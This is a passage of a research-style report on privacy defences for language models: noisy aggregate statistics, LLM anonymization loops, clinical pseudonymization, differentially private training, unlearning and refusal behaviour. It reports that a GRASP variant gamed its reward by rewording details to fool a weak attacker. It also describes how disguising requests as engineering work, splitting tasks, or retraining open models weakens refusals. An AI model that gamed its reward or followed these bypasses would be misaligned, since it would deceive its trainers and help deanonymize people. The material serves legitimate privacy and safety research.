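Chen and colleagues had an agent answer questions from each method's output, without access to the conversations. The table gives the share of answers on WildChat that a model judged correct. With fixed labels, a model invents the categories without seeing the data, while the method with discovered labels finds them through noisy counts.

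| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Fixed labels | 35.0% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Discovered labels | 45.3% | 46.3% | 45.3% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 53.3% | 58.7% |

SHIP did best with the most noise, which suggests that its scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to privacy. On a dataset of 838,000 conversations, the choice of categories seems to matter more than the amount of noise. Labels written without seeing the data did worse at every setting than labels discovered from it, which gives some idea of what a company loses by choosing its list of categories in advance.

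Urania scored low partly because its developers built it for open exploration, while the test asked specific questions about numbers and comparisons. The test may also favor SHIP, because the reference answers use three levels of categories, as SHIP does. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but have not measured the effect. SHIP failed on one task that they designed to be hard, recovering the order in which people moved between topics. Nearly all long sequences are different, so few pass the threshold.

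SHIP divides the part of its privacy limit reserved for finding categories equally among all attributes and levels, and the noise at each step grows with the square root of the number of steps. Asking about four attributes instead of one therefore doubles the noise, and more of the rare categories disappear.

### Rewriting until the guesses fail

To protect interviews or quotations, which can't be released as noisy counts, researchers have one model guess the writer's attributes and another edit the text until the guesses fail. Staab and colleagues introduced this method after their tests on Reddit profiles.

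*AgentStealth* (2025) gives an example that begins "Travelling with my husband has been one of our greatest joys". The guessing model infers that the writer is married, so the editor changes "my husband" to "a partner". The model still infers a relationship, but it finds no direct evidence of one once the editor changes the phrase to "others". The sentence is now safer, but researchers studying how couples travel can no longer use it.

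Later work tries to make the edits more precise or to make them with less computation. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the guessing model list the words and reasoning behind each guess, so the editor can see what to change. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that the loop tends to ruin texts when it runs on small local models, which is a problem for a hospital that can't send records to an outside company. *GRASP* (2026) trains a single model to rewrite the text, guess the attributes and judge whether the meaning has survived.

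A text can pass these checks and still identify its writer, because an agent with web search may need only a mention of an unusual project to find them. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested their own method, AURA, on 53 of Anthropic's published interviews in which an earlier attack had identified a person or a small group. An agent searches the web and lists the details that could identify the speaker. AURA then finds the passages to hide, and a model writes several possible replacements for those passages only. AURA picks the version that reveals the least or, if versions tie, the one that loses the least content.

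Three models then tried to identify the speakers. They succeeded with 26 to 40 of the 53 interviews after ordinary software had removed names and similar identifiers, 10 to 12 after the older loop, and 0 to 7 after AURA. The older loop checks eight standard attributes, such as age, job and home town. When AURA used the same eight, it protected privacy about as well as the older loop and kept more of the content, so its better protection probably comes from its tailored list of attributes.

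AURA kept 72% to 76% of the links between facts about the speakers and what they said, so it lost about a quarter of what a social scientist might want to compare, such as how chemists and teachers feel about AI. The privacy result is also uncertain, because even zero successes in 53 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of 5%. The attacking models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash) are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

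### Pseudonyms in clinical text

Hospitals more often replace only the identifiers. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) measured what this protects and what it loses on the same documents, including 400 German discharge letters and 58,636 emails from the energy company Enron. They combined 13 detectors and replaced anything that at least one flagged, either with a realistic false name or with a placeholder such as "[PERSON]".

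In the discharge letters, this method missed only one of 2,800 mentions of people, but it altered about 13% of the words that weren't identifiers. In the emails, it altered 38% of such words. Software that finds medications did only slightly worse on the altered letters. False names worked better than placeholders for tasks that involve recognizing names, but placeholders did less damage when software had to sort a letter into sections.

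Maier and colleagues then attacked the results. In one attack, they matched the most frequent false names to the most frequent real ones, which identified nobody. In another, they tried to recognize people from the words around their names in other documents. The table shows how often this attack ranked the right person first.

| Documents | Original text | After replacement | After replacement, with a trained attacker | Chance |
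|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 71.98% | 0.93% | 3.94% | 0.03% |
| Discharge letters | 2.73% | 0% | 0.71% | 0.48% |

The emails are good evidence that replacement works against this attack. Most of the remaining risk came from missed names. When the team replaced only what two detectors agreed on, the names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the untrained attack succeeded five times as often.

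The discharge letters show much less, because the attack hardly worked on them even before replacement. More than half of the patients appear in only one letter, and the letters describe everyone in similar words. The researchers had also inserted made-up names into already de-identified letters.

In a third attack, a language model had to pick the right name from ten candidates, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. On English court judgments, the model was right 99.5% of the time with the original text, 34% with placeholders and 11% with false names. Maier and colleagues suspect that the model had memorized some of the published cases and that the false names led it to wrong answers. But an attacker can turn every false name back into a placeholder, so 34% is the better estimate of the risk.

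Maier (2026), in a blog post also titled *The Text Beside the Image*, concludes that with enough detectors, replacing identifiers in clinical text "has become very safe". The study supports this for names, but it left all dates unchanged and did not test an agent with web search. If a letter gives the date of an accident and describes an unusual injury, such an agent could still find a news report that names the patient.

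## Trials of protections built in during training

A developer can also train a model not to memorize information about individuals in its training data, not to help users identify people, or not to reveal private details when it summarizes text. Each aim needs its own methods and tests, and a model that meets one may fail the others.

### Differentially private training

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal information. In ordinary training, software repeatedly calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to make a batch of texts more probable. Differentially private training reduces the risk of reproducing training data by limiting how much any one piece of text can change the model.

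1. Calculate a separate gradient g_i for each text in the batch.
2. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σC, and divide by the number of texts, B.

The result is

update = (1/B) × (Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + noise).

*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters, pretrained entirely this way. Each text was a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), B was about 518,000, and σ was 0.614. One sequence can therefore move the sum by at most C, or about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the noise. A pattern found in 1% of the sequences can move it by up to 5,180 times C, so the noise barely affects what the model learns about common patterns.

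One sequence could still be noticeable in a single update. But the training data contains about 12.7 billion sequences, so each is used in only about one update in 24,500, and an attacker does not know which. Google calculated an ε of at most 2 over all 100,000 updates. Ignoring the tiny δ term, an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a sequence was in the data could raise that estimate to at most 7%.

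This limit applies to each sequence, not to each person. Google sampled some documents up to seven times, and seven copies of a document have a combined ε of 14. For someone whose posts are spread over 500 sequences, ε would be 1,000, which gives almost no formal protection. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the people who have written the most online, who are also the people models recognize most easily.

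Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checking whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma reproduced none of the passages, even approximately, while every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy reproduced some. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but the test would not detect a model that had learned a fact about somebody and restated it in other words.

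### What private training costs

The table compares VaultGemma's accuracy with that of Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

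Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 comes from improvements unrelated to privacy, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older training recipe. The large drop in trivia performance is expected, since clipping and noise suppress anything that appears in only a few texts, such as a person's address or the capital of a small country.

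A year later, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained with differential privacy also state more falsehoods. The team fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI and science that the model had not seen. They then asked it to write articles on the same topics. Another model split each generated article into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average share of claims that were correct.

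| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on AI topics and 4.0 on science. Fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 16 improved it by only 0.9 and 1.5 points, so most of the benefit was lost even though an ε that large offers little formal protection. Human judges who checked some of the AI articles also found more unsupported claims in those from the private model.

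The private model often replaced rare facts with false ones, although Ramesh and colleagues had expected it to leave them out. A model trained this way might therefore protect a person's real history but invent a false one, which could also harm that person. However, the differences in the table are small and come from a single old model. Larger models trained on more data might lose less.

### Filtering and unlearning

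Developers can remove personal information before training begins. Google filtered certain kinds out of the data mixture used for both Gemma 2 and VaultGemma. Gemma 2 showed memorization and VaultGemma did not, so the filters alone were not enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes removing duplicates and filtering data with classifiers. Removing duplicates should help, because repeated text leaves much stronger traces. But a filter that deletes phone numbers would not delete a thousand forum posts about C++, even though a model can learn to recognize their author from them.

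Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a model already trained on it. A developer can remove it completely by training a new model without the data, but this is very expensive for large models. Cheaper methods train the existing model further so that it assigns the data a lower probability or stops answering questions about it. These methods don't guarantee that the information is gone.

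To make a model unlearn a person, a developer would first have to find everything about that person in the training data, including pages by other people and posts under pseudonyms. A user who wants the model to forget her pseudonymous account would have to tell the company that it is hers. Deleting the posts doesn't help with existing models because it leaves their weights unchanged, as Desai and colleagues point out.

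Checking that a model has forgotten somebody is also hard. Desai and colleagues found that, at its three lower reasoning settings, Claude Fable 5.2 identified none of the Reddit accounts it had rated unfamiliar, but at the highest setting it identified about 8% of them. A developer who tested unlearning only at a low setting might conclude that the knowledge was gone when the model could still recover it at a higher one.

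A model that had memorized nothing about any individual could still infer facts about people from text in its prompt. It could connect the commuter's hook turn to Melbourne because many texts mention the two together, and private training preserves such common knowledge. In CLIOPATRA, the target's illness was in the conversation that the pipeline was summarizing, so what the model had learned in training did not matter. Forgetting would help most against models that identify people from memory alone. But in the simulated interviews with people from r/IAmA, the best agents with web search identified far more of the interviewees than any model did from memory.

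### How often models refuse to identify people

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding refusals of harmful examples and helpful answers to harmless ones. Desai and colleagues gave models thousands of texts and asked who wrote each one. Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 refused most often, but on fewer than 2% of the texts. Fable also answered "anonymous" for some, so it gave no name for 6.9% in total. Only 50 of its 162 written refusals and "anonymous" answers mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Most of the others said there was too little evidence.

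Those figures come from the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Fable gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments (26%), compared with 14 (1%) through the API. The instructions that a product adds to each conversation may explain part of the difference. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that safety instructions on its chatbot site improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the API without them, but an attacker can avoid those instructions by using the API.

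In the most direct test of disguised requests, Yaosheng Xu of Purdue University wrote 18 requests to harm a specific person, in six categories such as scams, smear campaigns and deanonymization. He put them to 20 models, first openly, then hidden in business documents or presented as routine programming. Hall (2026) reports in *Our Free Systems Fall Grants program* that the models refused 84% of nearly 3,000 requests. When Xu asked openly, they refused only about half of the deanonymization requests but almost every request in the other categories. Refusals fell sharply when he presented the requests as ordinary engineering tasks, and the weaker models then complied most of the time.

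If Xu divided the requests evenly, only three were about deanonymization, so the figure of one half is rough. Hall concedes that some of these requests may seem banal, so models may have had good reason to answer them. The study measured whether models complied, not whether they found the right person. But real attackers would probably disguise their aims better than Xu did, so refusals may be less effective in practice than in the study.

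Refusals to locate photos were also rare in Bellingcat's latest test.

Anthropic's published results are broader. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes updated multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance. Anthropic says the model performs about as well overall as its predecessor and raises concerns earlier in a conversation. Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted unverified claims of authorization more readily than Opus 5 did, which could help an attacker who falsely claims to be doing approved research. The summary of these results combines many kinds of harm, so the overall rates are weak evidence about identification.

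Dividing a task into steps that each look harmless has also defeated refusals, as Li found with the interviews of scientists.

### What refusals cost legitimate users

Some jobs routinely involve identifying people and places. A journalist may need to find out where a photo of an air strike was taken, and a historian may want to know who wrote an unsigned pamphlet. Li notes that search tools can be used for good and bad purposes and that a model cannot verify a user's intent.

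Refusals can therefore affect many more honest users than attackers. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 requests to identify somebody are malicious, and that a model refuses half of these and 5% of the rest. It would refuse 50 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. Attackers can then reword their requests or switch to another model, and some legitimate users, such as journalists on a deadline, may give up.

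Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics. That is reassuring for someone who asks how stalkers find their victims, but less so for a journalist who asks the model to name someone, because a stalker would make the same request. Anthropic gives vetted people and organizations a version of the model with fewer restrictions for biology and cybersecurity. It could do the same for newsrooms and privacy researchers, though this would help established organizations more than freelancers.

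Refusals can also make a privacy audit misleading. The Imperial College team used Claude to attack Anthropic's data. If a model refuses to follow up a clue in such an audit, the attack appears to have failed, although someone with a less restricted model might have succeeded. Auditors should therefore use models that don't refuse, or at least count refusals separately.

### Rewards for appropriate disclosure

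When a model works with private records, it should use what the task requires and leave out the rest. One way to define this is contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which sharing information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting where people gave it. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her illness, but not to tell her employer. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time.

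A developer can turn this idea into a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to produce those that score well. A simple reward would be the share of the required facts that an answer includes minus the share of the inappropriate facts that it includes. In the example of the employee whose expense report revealed that he might be looking for another job, the report might need three facts about a lunch, while his calendar and search history contain two facts about the job search. An answer with all three required facts and one fact about the job search scores 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. An answer with only two required facts and nothing about the job search scores 0.67, and one with all three required facts and nothing about the job search scores 1.

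*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training of this kind that used only about 700 synthetic examples and also taught the model to reason about what was appropriate. The training substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark of agents' actions, without reducing task performance. In the MosaicLeaks experiment, a penalty for leaks cut the leaks from an agent's web searches by about four-fifths.

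Such a reward depends on a correct list of what is inappropriate. It works less well when each fact seems acceptable and only the combination identifies someone. *Loyal Agents* adds that these methods do not cover a strategic opponent who probes for information to use against the person the agent represents.

### Training a summarizer against an attacker

A developer can let an attacking model discover which details are dangerous instead of listing them in advance. The summarizer writes several versions of a summary, the attacker tries to infer something about a person from each, and the summarizer receives the reward

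R = U − λA,

where U is the summary's usefulness, A is the attacker's success rate, and λ determines how much privacy matters. The figures below are invented and describe three possible summaries of a cluster about bankruptcy.

| Summary | U | A | R, λ = 0.1 | R, λ = 1 | R, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users ask how to file for bankruptcy, among them the owner of a yarn shop in a Norwegian port | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.30 | −4.50 |
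| Users, including small business owners, ask how to file for bankruptcy | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Users ask about money | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.22 |

With λ = 1, the average reward is 0.46, so training makes summaries like the second one more likely and the other two less likely. The second has the highest reward for any λ between 0.2 and 5. Below that range, the model learns to expose the shop owner, and above it, the model learns to write summaries that give researchers almost no information.

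Researchers have tried similar rewards on single texts. *AgentStealth* weights privacy and usefulness equally (λ = 1). *GRASP* gives privacy a weight of 0.9 and usefulness 0.1, or roughly λ = 9. To keep the model from writing empty texts, *GRASP* rejects any rewrite that scores below 0.55 on usefulness or is less than half as long as the original. In the bankruptcy example, the usefulness minimum would eliminate the third summary, and the second would again have the highest reward.

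A model trained this way can exploit weaknesses in its reward. One version of *GRASP* penalized only correct guesses by the attacker. The model learned to keep revealing details but reword them just enough to mislead the small attacker used in training. A stronger attacker was harder to mislead and guessed correctly 43.0% of the time on a set of difficult texts, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalized every confident guess.

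The table shows how often that stronger attacker correctly inferred personal attributes from *GRASP*'s rewrites of comments by invented people. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned to imitate examples of good rewrites. Usefulness is the average of a model's scores for readability, preserved meaning and the absence of invented content.

| Text | Main set: attacker right | Main set: usefulness | Difficult set: attacker right | Difficult set: usefulness |
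|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 1.00 | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 0.91 | 56.4% | 0.92 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 0.73 | 37.7% | 0.77 |

Whether the last step was worthwhile depends on λ. With λ = 1, the reward on the main set would fall slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50, because the texts' usefulness fell more than the attacker's accuracy. With λ = 9, the reward would rise considerably. The average also makes the loss of content look smaller than it was. In a setting where the attacker's accuracy was 26.0%, the rewrites scored 0.99 for readability but only 0.61 for preserved meaning.

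*GRASP*'s advantage over simpler training is small. *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) presents a method in which a small model learns from a larger model's successful rewrites, without this kind of reinforcement learning. In *GRASP*'s tests, this method held the attacker to 26.2% with a usefulness of 0.79, compared with 26.0% and 0.82 for *GRASP*.

Training against one attacker may not protect against another. *PrivMeSA* (2026) tested this for a medical agent that consults an outside model about patients. The attacker was Google's Gemma 4 12B in training and GPT-5.6 Luna in the main test. For 371 of 453 visits, the two gave the same estimate of how many people fit the released details, and neither narrowed any patient down to ten people or fewer. This is encouraging, but both attackers used the same prompt, so the test did not show what an attacker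 with a different strategy could do.

### From single texts to aggregate outputs

As far as the literature to early December 2026 shows, none of the training methods above has been tested on aggregate outputs. *GRASP*, *AgentStealth* and the method that learns from a larger model rewrite one text at a time. *PrivMeSA* protects one patient's consultations, and the contextual-integrity training concerns what an agent reveals while it acts for a user. CLIOPATRA and Mehta's planted strings can measure leaks from cluster summaries, but those experiments did not include training a model to prevent them.

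Unlike Clio's privacy grader, which reads only the finished summary, a summarizer sees up to 50 facets, so it could learn to leave out any detail that appears in only one of them. That would have kept the illness out of the summary in CLIOPATRA's basic attack. An attacker could respond by planting each possible illness just often enough that one more mention would bring it into the summary. Urania's noisy counts limit what such an attacker could learn, but training a summarizer to omit rare details sets no such limit.

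The reward would also need to change, because A averages the attacker's success over everyone. If a summary lets the attacker identify one of 50 people with certainty and reveals nothing about the others, A is only 0.02. With λ = 1, the penalty is also 0.02, and a slight gain in the summary's usefulness could outweigh it. If A were the attacker's success against the most exposed person, the penalty would be 1. European regulators also require the risk to be insignificant for every person, so a low average would not satisfy them.

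### Models that others can retrain

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and a little training on suitable examples can remove its refusals or the habits it learned from contextual-integrity rewards. A model trained to anonymize text can also become a tool for attackers. *GRASP*'s model, for example, also learned to guess personal attributes, although it remains weaker at this than the best public models.

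Differential privacy is more durable because further training is a form of post-processing, which cannot weaken the limit on what VaultGemma reveals about its original training data. Further training could still add new personal data that the limit does not cover.

An attacker's ability to retrain a model matters most for refusals, because the attacker chooses which model to use. An outsider cannot replace the model that writes summaries inside an insights system, so if training made that model less likely to leak, it would still protect against an attacker who used an unrestricted model to read the published results.
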